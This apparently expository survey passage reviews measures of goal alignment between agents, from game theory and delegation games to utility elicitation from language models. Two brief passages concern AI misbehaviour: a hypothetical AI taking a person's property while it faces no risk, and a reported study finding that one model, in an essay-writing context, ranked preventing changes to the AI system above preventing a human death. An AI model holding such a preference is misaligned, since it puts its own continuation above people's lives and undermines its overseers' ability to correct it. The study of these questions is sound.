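*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) argues that two players' preferences agree or disagree to the same extent whatever happens in the game, so it gives every outcome some weight. The paper also points out that which outcomes are equilibria depends on how capable the players are, so weighting only equilibria would mix up what the players want with how well they play.

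This reply seems right for comparing terminal goals. Each person wanted money for themselves in both games, but the smaller game's rules always paid them the same amount, so this only became visible when the option of handing over $5 was added. But the objection is reasonable if the observer wants to predict how the two will get on in this game, where the extra option makes no difference.

### Kosoy's score for one player's action

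The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy answered Turner's question with a score that does depend on what the players do. Hold A's strategy fixed, and compare A's expected payoff with the worst and best that B could have given A:

score of B towards A = (A's payoff − worst) / (best − worst).

In the prisoner's dilemma, Row gets 0 if Column defects and 3 if Column cooperates, given that Row cooperates. If Row defects, these payoffs are 1 and 5. Either way, Column scores 0 for defecting, 1 for cooperating, and 0.6 for cooperating with probability 0.6. When both players defect, both score 0, as does a player who best-responds to a known strategy in a constant-sum game where the choice affects the payoffs. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator scores 1 and the defector 0, so the measure, unlike correlation, can differ between the two players.

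The formula doesn't include B's utilities. For the score to reflect B's goals, the observer has to assume that B chooses well for itself, for example by playing a best response to A's strategy. Alternatively, the observer can assume a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, however, the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads or tails at random. B's choice then makes no difference to A's expected payoff, so the score is 0/0. Kosoy suggests avoiding this by letting B choose after seeing A's strategy.

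Turner accepted this answer, but others objected that the score rates an action rather than an agent. A driver who shares the other driver's goal but swerves the wrong way gets a score of 0. The score can also change when power shifts but goals stay the same. For example, if an AI system takes a person's property because it can do so at no risk, then stops once the person can retaliate, its score rises from 0 to 1. Kosoy's score is therefore a good measure of how B treats A, but a poor measure of how their terminal goals are related.

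### Correspondence and conflict of interest

In 1978 the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed measuring shared interests in games with an index of correspondence, which is twice the covariance of the players' payoffs divided by the sum of their variances. It runs from −1 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma the two variances are equal, so the index equals the correlation, −0.69.

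Kelley and Thibaut also separated each player's payoff into the effects of the player's own action, the partner's action and the combination of the two. On average, switching from defection to cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1.5 and raises the partner's by 3.5, which helps explain the negative figure. The combination has a much smaller effect, raising or lowering both payoffs together by 0.25 from what the separate effects would give.

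The index depends on the units of the payoffs, which is a disadvantage when comparing goals. Multiplying Column's payoffs by 10 changes the index from −0.69 to −0.14, even though Column's preferences and the correlation stay the same. The observer should therefore first rescale both players' payoffs to have the same variance, which makes the index equal to the correlation.

In the 1960s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a measure of conflict of interest in bargaining. It uses a graph with one player's payoff on each axis. A rectangle on the graph has one corner at the payoffs the players get without an agreement and the opposite corner at the most that each could hope for. The conflict of interest is the share of the rectangle's area that lies beyond any agreement they could reach. If both can have their best outcome at once, the share is 0. If they are dividing a fixed sum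 of money that they lose if they fail to agree, it is 1/2, because a straight line from one player's best outcome to the other's cuts the rectangle in half.

To apply Axelrod's measure to the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players defect if they can't agree, and that they can agree on lotteries between cells. The rectangle is then a square from (1,1) to (5,5), with an area of 16. No agreement can reach 9.33 of that area, so the conflict of interest is 0.58, slightly more than when dividing a fixed sum. But neither player would agree to an outcome worse than mutual defection, which limits the other's payoff to 4.33. If the square ends at (4.33,4.33) instead, the conflict is only 0.40. The measure doesn't depend on the units of each player's payoffs, but it depends on what happens without an agreement, so it could change from one negotiation to another even if the players' goals stayed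 the same.

### Splitting a game into common and opposed parts

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai split any two-player game into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game, in which the two players' payoffs add up to 0. In each cell, the common part is the average of the two original payoffs, and the zero-sum part is each player's original payoff minus that average.

| Cell | Common part | Zero-sum part (Row, Column) |
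|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0, 0 |

From this split they calculate what they call the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. A player's coco value is the highest payoff in the common part plus the payoff that player can secure in the zero-sum part. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is 3 + 0 = 3 for each player. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), an early draft of their work, describes the coco value as a generalisation of John von Neumann's 1928 solution for two-player zero-sum games.

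The coco value determines how much each player should get, so it doesn't show how far their interests agree. *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games* (Demuynck, Seel and Tran, 2022) uses the same split into common and zero-sum parts to build a measure that does. According to an earlier version of the paper, the index rises with the share of the variation in payoffs that comes from the zero-sum part. In the prisoner's dilemma, the variance is 0.56 in the common part and 3.13 in the zero-sum part, so the zero-sum share is 0.85. Kelley and Thibaut's index equals 1 minus twice this share, here 1 − 1.69 = −0.69, so the zero-sum share depends on the players' units just as their index does.

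In an online appendix, Demuynck and colleagues give three games that show how the coco value differs from a measure of shared interests. In all three, the coco value is 95 for Row and 145 for Column, because the best common payoff is 120 and the zero-sum part is worth −25 to Row and 25 to Column. But the correlations between the players' payoffs are about −0.04, 1 and −0.99. The players have identical preferences in the second game, where Column always gets 50 more than Row, and disagree about almost everything in the third.

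### Correlations that depend on who is playing

*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) examines which games are good tests of an agent's social abilities. It distinguishes the ability to do well when other agents compete for the same rewards from the ability to do well when they share them. One way to tell which ability a game requires is to treat each player's position as a slot that different agents can fill, and to correlate the rewards of two slots across the possible line-ups of agents.

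Suppose each slot in the prisoner's dilemma is equally likely to be filled by an agent that always cooperates or one that always defects. All four cells are equally likely, and the correlation is −0.69 as before. Now suppose the game lasts for many rounds and the cooperator is replaced by an agent that plays tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average 3 each, and two defectors average 1 each. A mixed pair also averages about 1 each, because tit for tat loses to the defector only in the first round. The two players therefore do about equally well in every pairing, and the correlation is close to 1.

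A correlation between slots can usefully describe a test environment. But a correlation near 1 in records of repeated play doesn't show that the players share a goal, because they may just be reacting to each other in ways that make exploitation impossible.

The table compares the measures on the prisoner's dilemma and on the two extremes, for games where both players' payoffs have the same variance.

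| Measure | Constant-sum | Prisoner's dilemma | Common-payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over equally weighted cells | −1 | −0.69 | 1 |
| Kosoy's score for a best response | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kelley and Thibaut's correspondence | −1 | −0.69 | 1 |
| Axelrod's conflict of interest, with mutual defection as the no-agreement outcome | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Zero-sum share of payoff variance | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |

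### Delegation games

People increasingly interact through AI systems that act for them. Sourbut and colleagues call this a delegation game. Each person, or principal, has one agent, and only the agents act. Their joint choice gives one set of payoffs to the agents and another to the principals. There is a control problem when an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, and a cooperation problem when the agents fail to work well together. Either problem can come from differing preferences or from a lack of capability.

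In one example, two self-driving cars each take either the Autobahn or a beachfront road, and they slow each other down if they choose the same road.

| Routes | Car 1 | Passenger 1 | Car 2 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the Autobahn | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Car 1 Autobahn, car 2 beachfront | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Car 1 beachfront, car 2 Autobahn | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Both take the beachfront | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

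Sourbut and colleagues want separate measures of alignment and capability, both for individuals and for groups, that meet five conditions:

- Any combination of values for the four measures is possible.
- Individual alignment is perfect exactly when two players have identical preferences, and lowest exactly when they have opposite ones. Collective alignment is perfect exactly when all the players have identical preferences.
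- Maximally capable agents achieve the highest welfare available to them as a group, and if they are also perfectly aligned with their principals, the principals do too.
- If collective alignment is perfect, all players can get their best outcome at once.
- Changes to the numbers that leave individual preferences the same don't affect the individual measures, and changes that leave the group's overall preferences the same don't affect the collective ones.

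To measure individual alignment, they centre each utility function and divide it by its size, as STARC does for reward functions. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two results. The size can be any of a large class of norms, which are ways to measure a vector's length. The most familiar is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. With this norm and centring on the average, both vectors have length 1 and the squared distance between them is 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is their correlation, so

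individual alignment = 1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ) = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2).

Individual alignment is 1 minus the last term, the Pearson distance. Uncorrelated preferences have an alignment of 0.29. In the example, car 1 has a correlation of −0.16 with its passenger and an alignment of 0.24, while car 2 has a correlation of 0.98 and an alignment of 0.90.

Sourbut and colleagues themselves get 1/3 and 5/6 because they measure distance by the largest single difference, which simplifies the arithmetic. They warn that this norm breaks their second condition. With three outcomes, for example, the preferences (−1, 0, 1) are as far from (1, 1, −1) as from their exact opposite, (1, 0, −1). The Euclidean norm doesn't have this problem.

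### Collective alignment and the players' units

To measure collective alignment, Sourbut and colleagues imagine an agent that wants only the group's total welfare. They measure how far each player's preferences are from this agent's, average the distances and subtract the result from 1. The average gives more weight to players with larger centred utilities. For two players whose utilities are equally large, the Euclidean version again equals 1 minus the Pearson distance. The prisoner's dilemma therefore scores 0.08, compared with 0 for a constant-sum game and 1 for a common-payoff game. The two cars score 0.35, since their payoffs have a correlation of 0.15.

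Collective alignment depends on the relative units of the players' utilities as well as on how their preferences are related. Suppose two players have exactly opposite preferences, but one's utilities are nine times as large as the other's. The imaginary agent then mostly wants what the first player wants, and collective alignment is 0.64. This makes sense to someone who thinks the first player's interests are nine times as important. If the units are arbitrary, the observer should rescale both players' utilities to the same size before calculating collective alignment.

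Group size also affects the score. If n players have equally large utilities and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the Euclidean version is 1 − √((n − 1)(1 − ρ)/n). With uncorrelated preferences, this is 0.29 for two players but 0.05 for ten, so scores for groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

### Why high alignment isn't enough

Sourbut and colleagues measure capability by how the agents play. They compare an agent's payoff with what its worst and best responses to the others' play would give it, and its individual capability is the share of that gap it gains. Collective capability is the share of the gap between welfare in the worst equilibrium and the best possible welfare that the group is guaranteed to close when every member has full individual capability. In the example of the two cars, each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium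 has both on the Autobahn, with a total payoff of 6. Cars with perfect individual capability but no collective capability therefore get 6, although taking different roads would give them 8.

The passengers can do badly even if the cars cooperate perfectly. Either way of taking different roads is equally good for the cars, but one gives the passengers a total of 6 and the other gives them 10. In another case, Sourbut and colleagues set the cars' individual capabilities at 0.9 and 0.7 and their collective capability at 0.5. The cars then get at least 7 of their possible 8, but the passengers get between 5.5 and 9.125 of their possible 10.

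Perfect alignment between each agent and its principal doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. If two capable agents copy their principals' preferences in a prisoner's dilemma, both still defect. Sourbut and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible welfare. Their example has payoffs of 1, 1 − x/2, x/2 and 0, where x is small. If x is 0.01, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.995 and mutual defection gives 0.005. The correlation between the two players' payoffs over the four cells is about −0.01, so a correlation close to 0 doesn't mean that the players can safely ignore each other.

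High collective alignment can fail in the same way. Sourbut and colleagues use the traveller's dilemma, in which an airline loses two travellers' identical bags and asks each to name a value, commonly a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, plus $2 for the traveller who made it and minus $2 for the other. Each does better by undercutting the other by $1, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Yet the correlation between their payoffs over all pairs of claims is about 0.99, because both payoffs depend far more on the lower claim than on the $2 adjustment. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as such games get larger, collective alignment approaches 1 while in equilibrium the players get almost none of what they could have had.

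Perfect alignment and perfect capability guarantee only that nobody can make one principal better off without making another worse off. Suppose two principals would get 4 and 0 from one plan and 3 and 3 from another. Each agent shares its principal's preferences, but the first agent's utilities are five times its principal's, while the second agent's equal its principal's. The agents choose the first plan because it gives them a total of 20 and the second gives them 18, although the principals' total is then 4 instead of 6. Sourbut and colleagues call the missing condition calibration, which requires the ratio of a principal's utilities to their agent's to be the same for every principal-agent pair.

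Their main theorem combines these factors. The principals' average loss compared with the best possible welfare is at most

(4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

Here n is the number of principals, IAᵢ is the alignment between principal i and their agent, Mᵢ is the size of principal i's centred utilities, and K is a constant that depends on the norm. In the middle term, w* is the agents' highest possible average welfare, w₀ is their average welfare in the worst equilibrium if they are perfectly rational, and wₑ is their average welfare in the worst equilibrium given how rational they actually are. CC is the agents' collective capability, and r converts the middle term into the principals' units. R is the loss from poor calibration, which is zero if the ratios are equal or the agents all have the same preferences.

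Collective alignment also bounds the gap between the average of the players' individual best payoffs and the highest average payoff they can reach together. The gap is at most K times the average size of the players' utilities times (1 − collective alignment). In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's best payoff is 5 but the highest average is 3, so the gap is 2, while the bound with the Euclidean norm is 3.5. High collective alignment therefore limits the gap, but low collective alignment doesn't prove that the gap is large.

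### Experiments and estimates from samples

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes. They varied one of the four measures at a time from 0 to 1, kept the others at 0.9 and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. They also tested games with up to 1,000 outcomes and set the fixed measures at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The overall pattern remained, but the bounds became looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. These results confirm that the measures behave as intended in random games, but real interactions have more structure than random games do.

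In practice, nobody has the full table of payoffs. But an observer who can sample outcomes and see both parties' payoffs for each one can estimate alignment by applying the same formula to the sample. With 100 independently sampled outcomes and a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error is roughly 0.08 for the correlation and about 0.04 for individual alignment.

Capability is harder to estimate, because it requires comparing what agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and capable agents may never produce the worse outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. Dividing the lowest welfare seen when they act together by the highest then gives an upper limit on collective capability. This limit can be far too high. For example, if the two cars have perfect individual capability and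 a collective capability of 0.5, their total payoff is between 7 and 8, so the limit is 7/8, or 0.875. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, with up to 10,000 outcomes, estimates of alignment were much more accurate than those of capability.

But this assumes the observer knows the payoffs, and records of play usually show only which outcomes happened. As with reward functions, the sample also has to cover more than the agents' usual behaviour.

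### Populations of people and AI agents

Two players can have a correlation of −1, but three players can't all be exact opposites of each other, because two players who are both exact opposites of the third must agree with each other. If n players have equally large utilities, the average correlation between pairs can't be below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three players and −0.11 for ten. As Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out, two players in a three-player zero-sum game can cooperate against the third. The Kalais' split also works with more players, but according to *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, the coco value becomes more complicated because zero-sum games no longer have a simple value. *Coopetitive Index* (2025) measures the cooperative and competitive tendencies of a coalition in games that specify how much each possible coalition can earn. This helps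 in studying whether a coalition will hold together, but such games don't represent anything its members want beyond a share of the earnings.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a simpler score for mixed populations of people and AI agents. It is the probability that two randomly chosen agents have conflicting goals in a given area, such as food shopping. Each pair of goals has a conflict value from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). Each agent has at most one goal per area, and an agent with no goal in an area has no conflict with anyone there. To combine several areas, Kierans and colleagues multiply each pair of agents' conflict value in an area by the geometric mean of how much the two agents care about that area, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then average across areas.

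If a large population divides evenly between k mutually exclusive goals, the score is (k − 1)/k, or 0.5 for two goals and 0.9 for ten. Scores in their simulations approached this ceiling as the number of agents grew. Small populations can exceed it because agents aren't paired with themselves. For example, four agents split evenly between two goals score 0.67.

One of their case studies has a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. In food shopping, all three pairs have a conflict value of 0.1, because the customer wants convenience and the shop wants sales. In household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases while the recommender is meant to maximize the bill, so their conflict value is 0.9. The misalignment scores are 0.09 for food, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. The separate scores are more informative than the overall one, as they were for the agents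 who agree about food and disagree about housing.

A case study of self-driving cars and pedestrians shows how averaging across areas can hide a serious conflict. The study covers eight areas, including avoiding collisions with pedestrians, stopping at red lights and keeping to an appropriate speed. Pedestrians give avoiding pedestrian collisions a weight of 0.99 and cars give it 0.5, but most of the other weights are low. Both sides want to avoid failures in all eight areas, so the conflict is about how to avoid them. If this conflict is as high as possible and the population is half cars and half pedestrians, the overall conflict score is about 0.11, while the score for pedestrian collisions alone is 0.35.

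The conflict values in these examples are assumptions. If the agents' utilities are known, one could instead measure conflict as the share of outcome pairs that the two agents rank in opposite ways, which would give 5/6 for the prisoner's dilemma and 1/2 for H and A in the four-outcome example. These values would be reproducible, but they would still depend on the list of outcomes. Kierans and colleagues leave open how to learn agents' goals.

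The score also depends on who counts as part of the population. Suppose 10 people have one goal and 10 copies of an AI agent have a goal that completely conflicts with it. The score is 0.53. If someone makes 80 more copies, the score falls to 0.18, because most pairs now consist of two copies with the same goal. But for each person, the chance that another randomly chosen agent has a conflicting goal has risen from 0.53 to 0.91. When AI agents are easy to copy, anyone concerned about people should therefore calculate the score only for pairs that include at least one person.

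## Estimating goal correlation from choices

The measures so far assume known utilities or payoffs. Usually an observer has only a record of what two agents chose, and has to infer their goals before comparing them. This inference can go wrong because a system might not have a goal, its choices might fit many different goals, or an apparent terminal goal might be a means to something else.

### Whether the system has a goal

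*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To test whether it wants the cheese, the observer gives reaching the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, the observer then finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. Here, each of these behaviours is to go towards the cheese with some fixed probability. The observer picks the one that best predicts the mouse's actual moves and measures how much better it predicts them than a coin toss would.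 A probability of 80% predicts best, beating the coin toss by 0.28 bits per move. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0.

MEG stays the same if the observer rescales or shifts the utility function, as a measure of goals should. But a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, so MEG, like mutual information, has no sign. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever the behaviour does worse than chance.

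With that sign, an observer could also score A's behaviour against H's utility function. A positive score would show that A's behaviour serves H's goal, but not that A shares it. If there is always a heater next to the cheese, a mouse that wants only warmth scores as highly on getting cheese as a mouse that wants the cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score is objective, because it only measures how well a formal model fits the system. One of their arguments is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and on a grid with one piece of cheese it could make the same moves in each case. Looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because an observer who searches a neural network's internal activity for goals still has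 to decide which goals to look for.

MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. But if two mice compete for the same cheese, one that walks away may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best move depends on which is true. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that modelling each mouse's reasoning about the other soon takes too much computation.

They also describe cases where behaviour can't affect the outcome, such as a mouse on a grid with no cheese. These cases seem less serious because MEG is 0 in them. The objection about how finely to specify goals seems right, but an observer can still compare two agents by testing both against the same list of candidate goals. The result depends on the list, much as a correlation depends on the outcome weights.

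### Many goals fit the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's utility or reward function from its behaviour, but behaviour alone doesn't determine a unique answer. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything. Rescaling, potential shaping and the trade-off between beliefs and values, all described earlier, also leave behaviour unchanged. And an agent that maximises one goal behaves exactly like an agent with the opposite goal that always picks its worst option. Observers usually exclude the last possibility by assuming that agents choose reasonably well. If that assumption is wrong for only one of two agents, the estimated correlation between their goals has the wrong sign.

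An observer can learn very little about a correlation from a few choices. Suppose the observer doesn't know the utilities in the four-outcome example and sees only that H picks z and A picks x. The correlation could be −1, if A wants the exact opposite of what H wants. It could also be close to 1, if both like x and z almost equally and much more than w and y. Even if both pick z, the correlation could be about −0.58, if H cares only for y and z while A likes everything except y.

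Enough choices between outcomes and between gambles would determine the correlation, but a list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs even without gambles.

Analysts therefore add assumptions. A common version of inverse reinforcement learning, which MacDermott and colleagues adapted to create MEG, assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features the analyst has listed, and that behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. If the list omits something an agent wants, the method attributes the agent's choices to whichever listed feature occurs alongside it. If the list included cheese but not warmth, the hungry mouse and the cold one would appear to have identical goals.

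### Means that look like ends

Someone who wants money for a hospital and someone who wants it for a yacht make many of the same choices. Suppose an observer compares their preferences over ten equally weighted outcomes: the hospital, the yacht, four useful resources such as money and good contacts, and four things that neither can use. One person's only terminal goal is the hospital and the other's is the yacht, so the correlation between their terminal utilities is −0.11. But each will choose a resource over something useless because it helps them reach their goal. If the observer infers from these choices that each person values a resource 0.9 times as much as their goal, the estimated correlation is 0.53.

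Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that standard ways of learning rewards from human choices treat means as ends. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An AI assistant that can't tell which is true will not know whether to cook more vegetables or look for healthier ice cream.

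Marklund and colleagues distinguish a state's reward, which a person gets from being in it, from its value, which also includes the rewards the person can expect later. A common method of reward learning asks people to choose between short clips of behaviour and assumes that they choose by adding up the rewards within each clip. If people also consider where a clip leaves them, the method attributes later rewards to the clip's last state. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons between single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value.

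Even slightly mixing instrumental and terminal goals can be disastrous. One paper's example has three states: the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. The terminal goal has a large reward but always leads back to the common state, which takes a long time to leave. The instrumental goal gives a reward of -1 per step, and the agent can either stay there or move on to the terminal goal. For instance, the terminal goal might give a reward of 100, and each attempt to leave the common state might succeed 1 time in 100.

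| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Mixture of 95% reward and 5% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The best policy keeps returning to the terminal goal. Each round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, so the true reward is about 0.97 per step. Under the mixture, the same policy earns about 1.02 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 3.9. An agent that maximises the mixture therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. A share of value just over 2% is enough to cause this. Yet the mixture's correlation with the true reward is 0.999 over the three equally weighted states.

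Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding states are easy to stay in. The 2025 version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent had to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level, which ended the game. Its learned reward function rewarded reaching the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there.

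To find out whether an agent values something as an end or only as a means, an observer has to see whether the agent still chooses it when it has no advantage as a means. If Alice chooses ice cream once it is as healthy as vegetables, she was eating vegetables for her health. Similarly, if one agent wants money to build a hospital and another wants it to buy a yacht, they would no longer share a preference for money if it could buy neither.

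### Forced choices and Thurstonian utilities

It is easier to collect many choices from language models than from most other agents, because a researcher can put thousands of questions to a model. The usual procedure comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*:

1. Write a list of outcomes as short texts, such as "You receive a pet parrot".
2. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. The model must answer with one letter.
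3. Ask again with the outcomes in the opposite order, repeat both versions, and record how often the model chooses each outcome.
4. Fit utilities that predict these frequencies.
5. Check the fit on comparisons that weren't used to produce it, and count preference cycles, in which the model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x.
6. Compare the fitted utilities of different models.

Presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders prevents a preference for a letter from looking like a preference for an outcome. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so it correctly appears indifferent between them.

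The fit uses a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a normally distributed random variable, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The means serve as the utility function, and the comparison between models uses their cosine similarity. This equals the correlation if each model's utilities average 0.

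The gaps between these utilities are estimated from how consistently a model chooses, not from its attitude to gambles. If a model always chooses $20 over $10 and $1 million over $10, those two comparisons don't show which gap is larger. The estimate then depends on other comparisons where the model is less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also tested gambles. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which makes it more reasonable to treat those models' fitted utilities as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

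Researchers can compare every pair in a small list. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios. For longer lists, Mazeika and colleagues choose the pairs likely to be most informative.

Utilities can fit a model's choices well without representing its terminal goals. In another test, Mazeika and colleagues described 20 small situations in which some earlier states made a good final outcome more likely than others did. The more capable a model was, the more closely its utilities for the earlier states tended to match the chance of a good outcome. This pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. The results suggest that the models value some outcomes partly as means to others. Two models' utility vectors can then be similar because both models have learned which events usually lead to which outcomes.

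### Similarity and capability

Mazeika and colleagues applied the procedure to 500 outcomes and 23 language models, 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models had more consistent preferences, and the largest models' preferences formed cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. The cosine similarity between pairs of models' utilities rose substantially with capability, and the spread of utilities among models with similar MMLU scores fell as those scores rose. This held across model families.

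Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is training on overlapping data, which would be a common cause of the kind described earlier. Their experiment didn't vary the training data, so it didn't test this hypothesis.

The apparent convergence may also arise because more capable models give less noisy answers. Noise in either model's fitted utilities lowers the measured correlation, even if the models' underlying preferences stay the same. Suppose two models' underlying utilities have a correlation of 0.8. If 60% of the variance in each model's fitted utilities reflects its underlying preferences and the rest is unrelated noise, the measured correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the share rises to 90%, the measured correlation is 0.72. Since consistency rose with capability in the same experiment, reduced noise could explain at least some of the apparent convergence. Estimating each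 model's utilities twice, from separate sets of answers, would show how much it explains.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) estimated how strongly each model favours one side in each of many pairs of opposing opinions. These biases were positively correlated for most pairs of models, and the correlations tended to be stronger within a family, such as between two sizes of Gemma 3, than between models from different developers.

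*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models from four families rank 140 moral statements, and compared the structure of their rankings with that of rankings by 35 people. It found significant differences between families, and that a model could match people well overall but still differ from them in particular areas of morality. Because the scores measured similarity to people, two models with the same score could still rank the statements differently.

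### Decisions and self-reports

The highest correlations come from Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing one of ten values such as security, achievement or benevolence. This produced 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models, five from American developers and five from Chinese ones, chose an action in each question, except that Grok-4, which was slower, answered only a tenth of them. Huang and colleagues then calculated how often each model chose each value. The correlation between these profiles was 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 people who answered a sample of the questions, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

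These results don't show that the models have almost identical goals. Each profile contains only ten numbers, averaged over thousands of decisions, so two models could disagree about many individual questions and still have the same profile. The people's average profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average profile. This suggests that some values produced better advice in these situations, so anyone who wanted to give sensible advice would choose them more often.

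The contrast with people is probably exaggerated too. Each person's profile came from about 107 answers, while most models answered 75,000 questions, counting five wordings. Chance therefore affected the people's profiles much more, which lowered the correlations between them.

Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire that asks respondents how much they resemble people with various values. Gemini's answers had an average correlation of 0.70 with those of the other models, and every pair without Gemini correlated above 0.85. But a model's questionnaire profile had an average correlation of only 0.32 with its decision profile. The average for people was slightly higher, at 0.41. With ten values, correlations between unrelated profiles have a standard deviation of 0.33.

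On either test, the models' profiles were thus more similar to each other than each model's profile was to its own profile on the other test. If both tests measured the same stable terminal goals, a model's two profiles should have been similar. Someone using only one test could easily mistake a shared way of responding to that test for a shared goal.

Studies have also found a gap between language models' stated preferences and their behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the most capable models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour.

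### How context changes a model's utilities

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences depend on the task it is doing. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, made either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Its utility experiment used 50 outcomes in six categories, including human lives, money, animals and the AI system's own future.

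The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, and the rank correlation between a model's utilities in two contexts averaged 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and the changes were larger within some categories. For outcomes about human lives, the rank correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across the five models and was only 0.42 for Qwen3-30B.

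Exchange rates, which measure how much of one outcome is worth as much as another, varied even more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to 0 and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Some of this variation is probably noise, which would separate the highest and lowest of five estimates even if the true ratio never changed. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to 0. But some of the changes would matter in practice. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to the AI system above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script context and for none in the other three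 contexts.

Paraphrasing had a smaller effect than changing the context. In a related experiment, the models compared countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing how randomly the model chose its words.

A comparison between two models should therefore test both in the same contexts, and in more than one. Asking without a stated task doesn't avoid the problem, because Trhlik and colleagues found that having no stated task was itself one of the more unusual contexts.

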